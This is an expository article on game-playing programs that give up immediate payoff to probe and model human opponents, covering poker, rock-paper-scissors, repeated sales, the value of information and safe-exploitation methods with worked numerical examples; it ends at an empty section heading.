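# Game-playing agents that give up immediate gains to probe and model human opponents

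## What a probing move is, and the two ways to play against people

A program can play poker, Diplomacy or a bargaining game against people in two ways. It can work out a strategy that does well against anybody and always play that. Or it can estimate how a particular person plays, which researchers call opponent modelling, and adjust. Adjusting requires information about the person, and sometimes the quickest way to get it is to make a move that is slightly bad now but draws out a revealing reply.

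Suppose two poker players remain in a hand, the pot holds 60 chips, and one of them bets 40. The other thinks she has one chance in four of holding the better cards. If she calls (matches the bet), she wins 100 chips a quarter of the time and loses 40 the rest of the time, an average loss of 5 chips. If she folds (gives up the hand), she loses nothing more. On this hand alone she should fold, but then she will never find out what he had. Papp (1998) points out in *Opponent Modeling* that a player who wins uncontested need not reveal any cards, whereas a showdown, where the remaining players turn their cards over, lets an observer match the cards to the earlier betting. So she calls, loses, and sees that he bet 40 chips on a small pair, which most players would not have bet at all. For the rest of the evening she calls his late bets with middling hands that she would otherwise have folded.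 The first call was worth making if this change earns her more than the 5 chips she could expect to lose by calling.

That hand is invented, but programs have played this way. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (2005), Hoehn, Southey and colleagues had a program begin its matches by forcing as many showdowns as possible, whatever the cost, and then exploit what it had learned.

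### Probing, bluffing, exploiting and watching

A probing move is an action that a player chooses wholly or partly for what the other party's reply will reveal, even though it worsens the expected immediate outcome. The reply can be anything the move draws out, including the cards at a showdown. An informative move that is also the best one for the immediate outcome doesn't count, because it needs no special justification. A rough check is whether the player would make the same move if the two were never going to play again, in which case the woman in the example would have folded.

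A bluff is a bet on a weak hand, meant to make the opponent think the hand is strong and fold. It aims to change the opponent's beliefs, while a probing move aims to improve the player's own. These aims can conflict, because a bluffer hopes that nobody will see any cards, while a player who calls to probe pays to see some.

Exploitative play means leaving the safe strategy to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes, using what one already knows or suspects. That knowledge can be tentative. *SAGE* (2026) describes a hand played by a poker program that uses a language model. The program held only a king-high hand when the shared cards included a queen. Its reference strategy, computed without regard to the opponent, checked (declined to bet) 99.6% of the time in this situation. But the program assigned a 29.6% probability to the opponent being a "calling station", a player who calls far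 too often, and 19.8% to the next most likely type, a balanced player. It bet 4 chips to try to get a worse hand to call. The hand ended level, and that result doesn't show whether the bet was sound.

Passive observation means learning about someone from what they do anyway. The poker guide *The Philosophy of Poker, Chapter 4* recommends this approach, in which a player begins every match with a standard picture of an opponent and revises it after each decision the opponent makes. Watching gives up no immediate gains, but it is slow when revealing situations are rare, and in poker many of them end in a fold.

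One move can serve several of these purposes. A bet can be a bluff that also tests how easily the opponent folds, which is why the definition includes "wholly or partly". Poker players use the term "probe bet" much more narrowly than "probing move" is used here. In Texas Hold'em, a probe bet is a bet after the first three shared cards by a player who did not lead the earlier betting, when the player who did lead has declined to bet. Such a bet may simply be an attempt to win the pot, and a probing move need not be a bet.

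### Safe play and profitable play

Rock-paper-scissors shows what the safe strategy offers and what it gives up. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. (In a general-sum game, the players' total payoff can grow or shrink, so both may gain from an agreement or lose from a quarrel.) A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick one of the three throws at random, each with equal probability.

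In the 1920s the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game with two players has a value, the average result per game that a player can guarantee against any opponent. An equilibrium strategy secures at least that much. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. In Kuhn poker, a three-card miniature of poker, the value is negative for the first player, who loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even when both sides play perfectly. Hoehn and colleagues' program played first in this game.

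An opponent might throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the equilibrium strategy averages 0 per round against this opponent, as it does against everyone else. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Always throwing rock averages 0 and always throwing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this opponent.

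But always throwing paper is a terrible strategy in general, because an opponent who catches on can throw scissors and win every round. Each of those losses cancels the average profit from four rounds against the rock-heavy opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how much a perfectly informed opponent could gain against it, beyond the value of the game. It is 0 for the equilibrium, 0.25 for the rock-heavy opponent, and 1 for always throwing paper.

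Real people also have habits, though few are as lopsided as this invented opponent. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* cites research on rock-paper-scissors in which people who had just won a round were slightly more likely to repeat the winning throw. Someone who has just lost to rock should therefore lean towards paper.

An equilibrium player gains more from opponents' mistakes in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, because some poker mistakes, such as folding a very strong hand, lose money against almost any strategy. The equilibrium player profits from these mistakes without having to notice them, but cannot adjust to exploit the others. The right adjustment is to call more against someone who bluffs too much and fold more against someone who hardly ever bluffs, and a fixed strategy does neither. An equilibrium player does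 still bluff. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944, in a simplified form of poker, that bluffing is an essential part of optimal play. But a player who follows a fixed equilibrium has no reason to probe, since its guarantee holds against any opponent.

### Learning who the opponent is

An opponent model is a program's estimate of how a particular opponent acts in each situation. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define such models more broadly, as functions that use part of an interaction's history to predict something about another agent, such as its next action, general style or goal. They trace the word "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess. One of the oldest methods, from 1951, is to count past actions. If someone has thrown rock in 10 of 20 rounds, the estimated chance of rock in the next round is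 one half.

Counting fails under hidden information, where players know things that others cannot see. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) show why with a tiny poker game in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*. Each player puts in $1. Player 1 gets a king or a jack with equal chance, and player 2 always has a queen. Player 1 bets either $10 or $1, and player 2 calls or folds. If player 2 folds to a $10 bet, the card stays hidden, so player 2 cannot tell whether to count the bet as one made with a king or with a jack.

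Bayes' rule handles this by spreading belief over the possible types of opponent:

P(type | observation) = P(observation | type) × P(type) / P(observation)

In words, each type gains or loses credibility according to how well it would have predicted what happened. Suppose player 2 starts out thinking that player 1 is equally likely to be reckless or careful. (The types and their frequencies are made up for illustration.) The reckless type bets big with either card. The careful type bets big with every king but with only one jack in five, which comes to 60% of all deals. Player 1 bets big. The probability that player 1 is reckless rises from 50% to

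(1.0 × 0.5) / (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 62.5%.

Player 2 learns that much by passive observation, and learns nothing more by folding. Calling reveals the card. The reckless type bets big with a jack in 50% of deals and the careful type in 10%, so seeing a jack raises the probability of "reckless" to 83%. Seeing a king returns it to 50%, because both types always bet big with kings.

After a big bet, the chance of a jack is 37.5%. Calling wins $11 against a jack and loses $11 against a king, an average loss of $2.75, while folding loses the $1 already in the pot. Player 2 therefore pays an average of $1.75 more to call and see the card. If it is a jack, calling the next big bet is better than folding even without counting the information gained, but by only about 21 cents. A player certain of facing the reckless type would gain an average of $1 on each big bet by calling instead of folding.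 Whether the information is worth $1.75 depends on how many hands are left. This is a question about the value of information, which is how much better one expects to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding before.

Ganzfried and Sun themselves assumed, to keep the analysis simple, that player 2 never sees the card, and said that this was unrealistic because a call would show it. They also proved that a strategy's expected payoff against a range of possible opponents equals its payoff against the average of those opponents, weighted by probability. The 37.5% above is such an average. On the last hand of a match, the best move therefore depends only on this average, however uncertain the player is about the opponent's type. Probing to reduce that uncertainty is useful only when there are later decisions to improve.

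A model can also be wrong. Ganzfried and Sun proved that, in general, a slightly wrong model reduces earnings only slightly. If the rock-heavy player really throws rock 45% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 30%, for example, always throwing paper still earns an average of 0.15 per round. Larger errors can come from a short and noisy sample, an opponent who fits none of the types that the program considers, or an opponent who changes. A person may play timidly on purpose, wait for the program to start taking advantage, and then turn aggressive. A program that gives up immediate gains to probe such a person gets misleading information in return.

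### Poker, Diplomacy and bargaining

In poker, the hidden information is the cards. Players must bet before they know who is ahead, infer the others' hands from their bets, and avoid revealing their own hands through patterns in their play.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Every turn the players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and then reveal them all at once. There are no dice, and every army and fleet has the same strength, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only with support from other units, often another player's. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 "supply centres" on the map. Players can see all the pieces, but not what the others have promised each other. They also can't be sure that anyone means a promise, because the rules don't require players to keep them.

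In a bargaining example from Albrecht and Stone, two agents negotiate the cost, size and colour of a car. Each side knows its own priorities and has to guess the other's. A lowball offer can show how badly the other side wants the deal, but it risks delaying the deal or losing it.

Von Neumann's guarantee covers two-player poker but not Diplomacy or bargaining, and small games show why. In one such game, three players each secretly name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, they each win 1 and the third loses 2; otherwise everyone gets 0. The game is zero-sum, and if Anna and Ben name each other, the three are in equilibrium whatever Carl does. Carl cannot do better by changing his choice, so he is also playing an equilibrium strategy, but he loses 2 every time. With three players, two can ally against the third, and no strategy protects a player from being the one left out.

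Games in which both players can gain pose a different problem. Suppose two people each demand a share of $10. They get what they asked for if the demands total no more than $10, and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for either person to demand $7 and the other $3. If each person plays their part in whichever of these equilibria they prefer, both demand $7 and get nothing. Ganzfried and Sun point out that an equilibrium strategy has no performance guarantee when there are many equilibria and the other players may be following a different one, or none. Finding an equilibrium is also much harder in these games, and researchers widely conjecture that no fast general method exists.

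Equilibrium-style play can still succeed with more players. Ganzfried and Sun mention a program that did well at three-player poker, although there was no theoretical reason to expect it, and Scientific American dates the first superhuman program for multiplayer Texas Hold'em to 2019. But these successes were observed in particular games against particular opponents, whereas success in two-player zero-sum games has been proved mathematically.

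### What professional poker players do

Professional poker players call the equilibrium approach "game theory optimal", or GTO, and study it with solvers, programs that approximate equilibrium strategies. Liv Boeree, a former professional and World Series of Poker champion, told Scientific American that players who refused to work with solvers mostly "got left behind".

They still depart from it on purpose. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025), which describes poker programs designed to maximise profit, says the usual rule is to deviate when the expected gain from a weaker player's habits outweighs the risk of being countered. Some teachers advise starting a tournament close to equilibrium and exploiting opponents only after watching them for a while. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, said that any such adjustment makes you "exploitable yourself", and that he adjusts less against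 people he considers at least as good as he is.

This is good evidence that experts think a fixed equilibrium wins less money than it could. It is weaker evidence for probing, because these players describe learning by watching. Some poker advice is openly hostile to paying to see an opponent's cards. In *The Curiosity Leak*, Sutton describes players in low-stakes live games who call when they know they are beaten because they "need to know", and warns that the habit ruins their results over time. The arithmetic of the king-and-jack game supports Sutton's warning whenever the caller has no plan for using the answer, because the caller loses $1.75 and then responds to the next big bet the same way as before.

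## What information about an opponent is worth, and what seeking it can cost

A formula makes the value of information precise. Suppose a player has to choose an action a, and could first see an observation o, such as an opponent's cards. If u is the payoff and E is an average weighted by probability, the value of information is

VOI = E_o[ max_a E(u | a, o) ] − max_a E(u | a).

The first term is what the player expects to earn by seeing o and then choosing the best action given o. The second is what they expect to earn by choosing straight away. The difference can't be negative, because a player who has seen o can still do whatever they would have done without it. It is zero when the same action is best whatever o is.

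In a simple example, a seller meets the same buyer in each of N rounds and names one price per round. The buyer values the good at either 60 or 100, with equal chance, and this value never changes. The seller has no costs and doesn't know the buyer's value. For now, the buyer accepts any price up to that value.

Asking 60 always makes the sale and earns 60N over N rounds. Asking 100 in the first round makes the sale only half the time, for an average of 50, so it costs 10 in expectation. But the reply reveals the buyer's value. The seller then asks 100 in every later round if the buyer accepted and 60 if the buyer refused, which averages 80 a round. The expected total is 50 + 80(N − 1), or 80N − 30. Compared with always asking 60, the probe loses 10 with one round, but earns 130 against 120 with two rounds and 770 against 600 with ten. In the terms of the formula, knowing the buyer's value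 is worth 20 in each later round, so the probe is worthwhile when 20(N − 1) exceeds 10.

Asking the high price is also less worthwhile when few buyers would accept it. If only one buyer in ten values the good at 100, asking 100 earns an average of 10 in the first round instead of 60, and the buyer's answer is worth an average of only 4 in each later round. The seller then needs at least 14 rounds in total to come out ahead.

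### Planning with a hidden opponent type

The general version of the seller's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which someone acts repeatedly while part of the situation stays hidden. Here the hidden part is the opponent's type. The player keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each type, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reply. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, give an equation for the best achievable value in situation s with belief b. In simplified form it is

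V(s, b) = max_a E[ r + γV(s′, b′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and b′ are the next situation and the updated belief, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An action affects this value through r and s′, as in any planning problem, but also through b′, because different actions draw out different replies. For the seller, b is just the chance that the buyer's value is 100. Asking 60 earns a certain 60 but leaves b where it was, because both kinds of buyer accept. Asking 100 earns less on average and moves b to 0 or 1. The equation has no separate bonus for exploring. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021) states the consequence exactly: the optimal player gathers information about others if and only if doing so raises its expected reward within the time available. (Some researchers do pay a program directly for reducing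 its uncertainty, an amount called information gain, even if no decision depends on the result.)

### From machines to opponents

The idea that one action can do a job and gather information at the same time comes from engineering. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum set it out in "Dual Control Theory", a series of papers from 1960 and 1961 listed in his institute's biography, *Alexander A. Feldbaum*. If it is unclear how strongly a machine responds to its input, a controller can estimate the response by varying the input. But each variation also moves the machine, perhaps in the wrong direction.

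*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) divides the expected cost of an input into three terms: the cost if every estimate were exact, a caution term and a probing term. In the paper's worked example, a larger input increases the caution term, because its effect on a poorly understood system is unpredictable, but reduces the probing term, because it shows more clearly how the system responds.

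They then simulated seven versions of a two-step problem. In one version, the best initial estimate was that the input had no effect. A controller that treated this estimate as correct applied no input, learned nothing and had an average cost of 24.1. Bar-Shalom and Tse's algorithm, which counts the value of learning, deliberately applied an input at the first step and lowered the average cost to 18.7. The lowest achievable cost was 17.6. In the other six versions, caution mattered more than probing, and a simpler controller that didn't anticipate any learning did better than the probing algorithm. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed this partly to the short horizon and partly to "accidental learning", since almost any sensible input taught the controller something. Accidental learning is the same as passive observation, so a probing move is worth only what it reveals beyond what ordinary play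 would have revealed.

Economists soon applied dual control to prices. *Dynamics Stochastic Modeling* credits Pekelman and Rausser with recognising in 1978 that a firm can vary its prices to learn how demand responds, and that the best price balances current profit against this information.

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch applied similar reasoning to opponents in the 1990s, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), Carmel and Markovitch built a program that learned a model of its rival, and found that adding exploration could improve its results significantly. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), they replaced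 the single model with a probability distribution over many models. Their program scored each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of the opponent. It did this by working through the replies each possible opponent might give, what it would believe after each reply, its next action, and so on. This method beat other ways of exploring in their experiments.

In this work and a follow-up in 1999, they represented opponents as simple automata, which always respond the same way to the same history. That makes probing look unusually attractive, since one reply can rule out a whole set of models. Albrecht and Stone caution that such models cannot represent deliberate randomness or mistakes, which people often make.

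### Why programs settle for approximations

Looking ahead soon becomes impossible. If a player has five actions and the opponent has five replies, one round can go 25 ways and ten rounds about 95 trillion. An exact solution also needs a value for every possible belief about the opponent, and beliefs vary continuously.

*Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) proposed two shortcuts, one of which looks a single step ahead. The program works out how the result of each action would change its beliefs, then values the future as though it would learn nothing more after that.

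The other shortcut estimates what it would be worth to learn an action's true value. Suppose the top-rated action has an estimated value of 10 and the second has 8. Learning that the first is really worth 5 gains 3, because the program would switch to the second. Learning that the second is really worth 12 gains 2. Learning that the first is worth 9 gains nothing, because the program would still choose it. The program averages these gains over several guesses about how the game works, then adds the average to the action's expected value. This tends to overrate exploring, because it assumes that trying an action once reveals its true value, when one try reveals much less.

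Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested both shortcuts in games where two learning programs receive the same payoff. In one game there were two good ways to coordinate, each worth 10, and a safe one worth 2. If the programs tried for different good ones, they lost 20. Earlier methods designed to reach the best outcome did so in virtually all of 30 runs, but they incurred so many penalties along the way that the new methods earned much more in total, with early rewards counting for more than late ones. A general-purpose learning rule did beat one of the new methods when later rewards counted for much less. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier then raised the penalty to 100. Versions of their programs with good prior knowledge of the payoffs settled for the safe 2 in about three-quarters of the runs, because finding the payoff of 10 meant risking too much. They still finished well ahead of the older methods.

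More recent planners combine several shortcuts. In Zhu and Lin's framework, a planner looks a few moves ahead while updating its beliefs, looks further ahead with its beliefs fixed, and then roughly estimates the value of the rest of the game. When there are too many replies to list, it samples some of them and concentrates its search on promising moves. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* does most of the computation in advance by training a program to approximate the optimal player.

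Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on grids where one agent must reach its goal without hitting others, whose goals it doesn't know. They scored planners by average number of moves, counting a collision as 256. A cautious rule excluded any move that could end in a collision, took the shortest remaining route, and walked around agents that had stopped. With two agents on the smallest map, it averaged 4.95 moves against ordinary goal-seeking agents, while the most thorough planners averaged 4.7 to 4.8. With 50 agents, the cautious rule scored 75 and the best tree-search planner scored 119. The collision penalty in this game is unusually large, which favours caution. Still, playing safe may be the better choice when a program cannot work out what a move would reveal.

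Zhu and Lin assume that the other agents ignore the history of play and don't learn during the game, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Without it, the seller's calculations would give very different results.

### Opponents who see the probe coming

Suppose the buyer understands how the seller will use the answer. A buyer who values the good at 100 gains nothing by accepting a price of 100, and would then face the same price in every later round. By refusing, this buyer looks like one who values the good at 60, and so pays 60 from then on and gains 40 each time. Both kinds of buyer therefore refuse. The seller learns nothing and goes back to asking 60, having earned nothing in the first round, so the probe costs 60 instead of 10.

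| Rounds | Always ask 60 | Ask 100 first, buyer takes prices at face value | Ask 100 first, buyer looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 60 |
| 5 | 300 | 370 | 240 |
| 10 | 600 | 770 | 540 |

Lowering the probing price doesn't help. With two rounds, a buyer with a value of 100 who accepts a price p gains 100 − p in the first round and nothing in the second, while a buyer with the same value who refuses gains 40 in the second. That buyer therefore accepts only if p is 60 or less, but every buyer accepts 60, so accepting it doesn't reveal a buyer's value. With more rounds, refusing is even more attractive.

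The argument that information never hurts does not apply here, because it assumes that nobody shapes the observation to influence the decision, and the buyer chooses the reply with the seller's next move in mind. The buyer has an incentive to mislead because the two have opposed interests. That incentive would disappear in an assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant share one goal that only the person knows at the start.

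Economists call a closely related problem the ratchet effect. If a regulator raises a firm's target every time the firm beats it, the firm has a reason to hold back. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) connects the effect to repeated sales and cites work on it going back to 1980.

In a long relationship the loss can be very large. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, imagine someone selling a fresh fish to the same buyer every day. They report a result from Hart and Tirole (1988) and Schmidt (1993) that if the number of days is fixed and the seller can't make binding promises about future prices, then in every equilibrium the seller asks the lowest possible price on all but the last few days.

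If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a seller who could promise to charge 1/2 every day would earn an average of 1/4 a day, or 25 over 100 days. Without any promise, total revenue doesn't grow with the number of days. Devanur and colleagues found that the seller can recover part of the loss by promising never to raise the price after a purchase, which limits how the seller can use what the buyer reveals. Revenue over n days then grows roughly as the square root of n/2, which is about 7 for 100 days.

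Real buyers differ in how far ahead they look. In the ten-round example, the probe gains 170 if every buyer takes prices at face value and loses 60 if every buyer looks ahead. It breaks even when about 26% of buyers take prices at face value, compared with 86% when there are only two rounds.

Patel and colleagues let the seller choose any price and let buyers who look ahead respond to it. In their two-round model, with buyers' values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the seller's best plan changes abruptly when about 63% of buyers look ahead. The seller starts high and lowers the price if the share is smaller, but starts low and raises it if the share is larger. When nearly all buyers look ahead, adding a few who don't reduces the seller's revenue, because a refusal becomes a more convincing sign of a low value and the buyers who look ahead refuse more often. The seller's prospects are better when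 the relationship has no fixed end. Even a tiny share of buyers who don't look ahead then rules out the equilibrium in which the seller never learns anything. In a natural class of the remaining equilibria, the seller earns at least a fixed fraction of what binding promises would bring, provided the players aren't almost perfectly patient.

### A probe that cannot be taken back

If the buyer refuses 100, the seller can still go back to asking 60, but some probes cannot be undone. One example is in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0. Each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The partner is one of two types. One always cooperates, and the other cooperates until the first defection and never again.

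Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 with either partner. Defecting throughout earns 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 against the unconditional cooperator. Against the unforgiving partner, it earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates unconditionally, defecting has the higher expected payoff when 50p + 14(1 − p) is more than 30, or p is more than 4/9.

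A player who always cooperates never learns the partner's type, because both types always cooperate with a cooperator. The player has to defect to tell them apart. Suppose p is 1/4. If a reliable source revealed the partner's type, the player would defect against the unconditional cooperator, cooperate with the other type, and expect 35, which is 5 more than from cooperating without knowing the type. A player who defects to find out expects only 23, which is 7 less than from cooperating without knowing. The information has positive value, but defecting to get it loses more than the information is worth.

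A program that looks ahead will avoid this mistake if its list of possible opponents includes the unforgiving type, but otherwise it has no reason to hold back. Albrecht and Stone warn that exploratory actions can change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways, and they describe safe exploration as an open problem that has received little attention since Carmel and Markovitch raised it in 1998. They compare it with designing scientific experiments, where researchers usually know in advance what resources each test will use, whereas the long-run losses from testing another agent are unknown at the start.

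### The three costs of probing, and what people do

A probing move can lose the player some immediate reward, make the opponent harder to play against, or produce false information. The player can usually estimate the lost reward before moving, and in two-player zero-sum games can also set a limit on it. The other two risks are harder to estimate because they depend on the opponent's hidden type, which the probe is meant to reveal.

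Because replies may be false, a player also can't be sure how far to trust them. When a buyer refuses a price of 100, a seller who lowers it to 60 gives up 40 a round if the buyer's value is really 100. A seller who keeps asking 100 gives up 60 a round if the value is really 60. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) studies this trade-off for a player whose beliefs about others' types may be wrong. It proves upper and lower bounds on how well any strategy can both gain from trusting those beliefs and protect the player if they are false.

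All these calculations start from a list of opponent types and a probability for each. When the opponents are people, both have to come from data. The ten-round seller, for example, needs to know whether more than 26% of buyers take prices at face value. Such data is plentiful for the prisoner's dilemma. Breitmoser (2018) reanalysed 145,000 decisions from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments and concluded that people play what he calls semi-grim strategies, which involve chance. A semi-grim player is likely to cooperate after both sides have cooperated, unlikely to after both have defected, and somewhere in between after only one has. Neither partner in the example above plays this way. Against a semi-grim player, a single defection doesn't end cooperation for certain, but a program also learns much less from the reply, so it may have to give up payoff on several probes.

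People also change with experience. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated players who learn from one repeated game to the next, but whose learning affects only their opening move in each game. Every later move depends only on what happened in the previous round. This model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated ones. If it is right, a program that probes a person in one match may find that the same person opens the next one differently. Albrecht and Stone call changing behaviour notoriously difficult to model, and note that many methods still assume behaviour is fixed. That assumption is especially likely to fail with people.

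## Guarantees: exploiting an opponent without risking more than a set amount

An opponent model may be wrong, especially when the opponent is a person. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can still limit how much it loses if the model is wrong, because it can calculate how each of its strategies would do against the strongest possible opponent without knowing anything about the actual one.

Against the rock-heavy player from earlier, always throwing paper earns an average of 0.25 a round, but it could lose 1 a round to someone else. Suppose a program has a loss budget that lets it risk an average of 0.1 a round. It could throw paper in one round in ten, chosen at random, and play the equilibrium strategy in the rest, which earns 0.025 a round against the rock-heavy player. Throwing rock 33.3% of the time, paper 43.3% and scissors 23.3% earns 0.05 for the same risk. The first strategy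 loses 0.1 a round to an opponent who always throws scissors but breaks even against one who always throws paper. The second loses 0.1 a round to both, but it throws scissors less often, which helps against someone who favours rock.

### An allowance that changes with results

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game, whoever the opponent is. Their program plays the ε-safe strategy that does best against its opponent model.

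A fixed ε is a poor compromise. If it is small, the program earns little even when its model is right, and if it is large, the program can go on losing when its model is wrong. McCracken and Bowling therefore change it after every round:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + f(t+1) + V_t − v.

Here v is the value of the game, V_t is the average payoff of the program's strategy against the move the opponent actually made, and f is a small extra allowance that shrinks over time. In rock-paper-scissors, f is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. When the model works, V_t exceeds v and the program may risk more; when the model fails, the program may risk less.

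Against an opponent who punishes the program as much as possible in every round, the expected loss over 1,000 rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 points. The average loss per round approaches zero as the match gets longer, but the program can still score below the value of the game in a match of any fixed length. Jeary and Turrini (2023) consider this the method's main theoretical weakness in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

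McCracken and Bowling tested the rule on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each designed to predict its opponents. They ran tournaments in which every program played 1,000 rounds against every other, and compared each program's score with and without the rule. Fifteen programs did significantly better with it and none did significantly worse. Five had negative scores without the rule, and all 24 had positive scores with it. The weakest predictors gained most, as expected from a rule that limits the damage of bad predictions.

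### Assuming that the model is only partly right

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a different approach, the restricted Nash response. The program computes an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays however they like, including in the way that hurts the program most. With p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

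Against the rock-heavy player, the program plays the equilibrium strategy if p is below 2/3 and always throws paper if p is above 8/9. Between those values, it throws paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, because rock beats the scissors an opponent could use to punish paper. This mixed strategy earns two-thirds as much as always throwing paper and is one-third as exploitable.

| Rock / paper / scissors | Average gain against the rock-heavy player | Largest average loss to any opponent |
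|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 33% / 43% / 23% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 33% / 67% / 0% | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.25 | 1 |

The trade-off is similarly favorable in poker. Ganzfried and Sun report that restricted Nash responses with p at 0.95 or 0.99 exploited opponents almost as well as a best response did and were much less exploitable. They still consider the method too cautious, because it is designed for an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy whenever they depart from the model. They argue that a program with fairly high confidence in its model should prepare for an opponent whose play is close to the model. That makes sense when the model's errors come from a small sample, but less so when the opponent is deliberately misleading the program.

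Choosing p also doesn't set a limit on losses. The same p can produce a safe strategy for one opponent model and a risky one for another, so each strategy's exploitability has to be measured afterwards.

### Gifts, and winnings that came from luck

One goal is to exploit opponents while keeping the program's expected payoff over the whole match at or above the value of the game. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved the conjecture. The disproof is in Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, the journal version of a 2012 conference paper.

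The method depends on gifts, which an opponent gives by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the program's equilibrium strategies. That equilibrium strategy then earns more than the value of the game, and the program can risk the difference later.

It isn't safe for a program to exploit an opponent by risking whatever it has won so far, though this is the obvious approach. Suppose a program plays two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. It plays the equilibrium strategy in the first round and, if it wins, plays paper on a hunch in the second. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy again. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing the first round. One time in three, the program wins and then loses, for a total of 0. One time in three, it loses the first round and breaks even on average in the second, for an expected total of −1. If the first round is a tie, its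 expected total is 0. Overall it expects to lose 1/3 of a point, although the value of the game is 0. The first-round win was luck, and the program needed to keep it to offset the equal chance of losing that round.

Now suppose the rules also let a player forfeit a round and lose 1 point. Forfeiting is a mistake, because the opponent loses the point whatever the program throws. The program is then 1 point ahead and can throw paper in the next round. If the opponent answers with scissors, the program is back at 0, which is all the equilibrium guaranteed.

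So the program has to keep track of expected winnings instead of actual ones. It starts with a balance k of zero and updates it after each round:

k_(t+1) = k_t + u_t − v,

where u_t is what its strategy could expect to earn given the opponent's action. The program only plays strategies whose exploitability is at most k_t, so the balance can't fall below zero. Adding up the rounds shows that its expected total over T rounds is at least T times the value of the game. The balance can grow while the program is losing chips, for instance when an opponent makes a terrible call and then draws the one card that saves them.

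This is McCracken and Bowling's rule without the extra allowance f, so the guarantee holds for a match of any length. In poker, the program also has to estimate how big the opponent's mistake was. Jeary and Turrini describe a cautious way to do this when players reveal their cards after every hand. The program assumes that the opponent would have played every other possible hand in the most damaging way, and counts only the gain that remains under that assumption.

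Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because its equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0 against every throw. No throw is a mistake against that strategy, so the balance stays at zero. The rock-heavy player can be exploited only by someone willing to risk a loss. In poker there are gifts, such as folding a very strong hand, but a program that follows this rule still can't risk anything on a probing move until the opponent has made such a mistake.

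The risk needed to start exploiting can be small, though. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a program in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit weak strategies with "essentially no expected risk". The program combines equilibrium play with regret minimisation, which covers learning methods that in the long run do almost as well as the best single strategy would have.

### When the equilibrium is only approximate

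Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which is impractical to compute for full-sized poker. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, by Jeary and Turrini's count. Programs instead solve a simplified version that groups similar hands and bet sizes, then translate the solution back to the full game. The result is an approximate equilibrium with some weaknesses.

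Jeary and Turrini's solution is to count gifts from the worst-case payoff of the program's starting strategy instead of from the value of the game. If that strategy could lose up to 0.02 chips a hand more than an exact equilibrium, the exploiting program could too, but no more. In simplified poker, their modified algorithms did better than the fixed strategies they started from. However, an opponent who plays well can also add to the balance of gifts, by failing to find the starting strategy's weaknesses.

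*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the fact that strategies for complex games are already exploitable, and proposes a looser standard called adaptation safety.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

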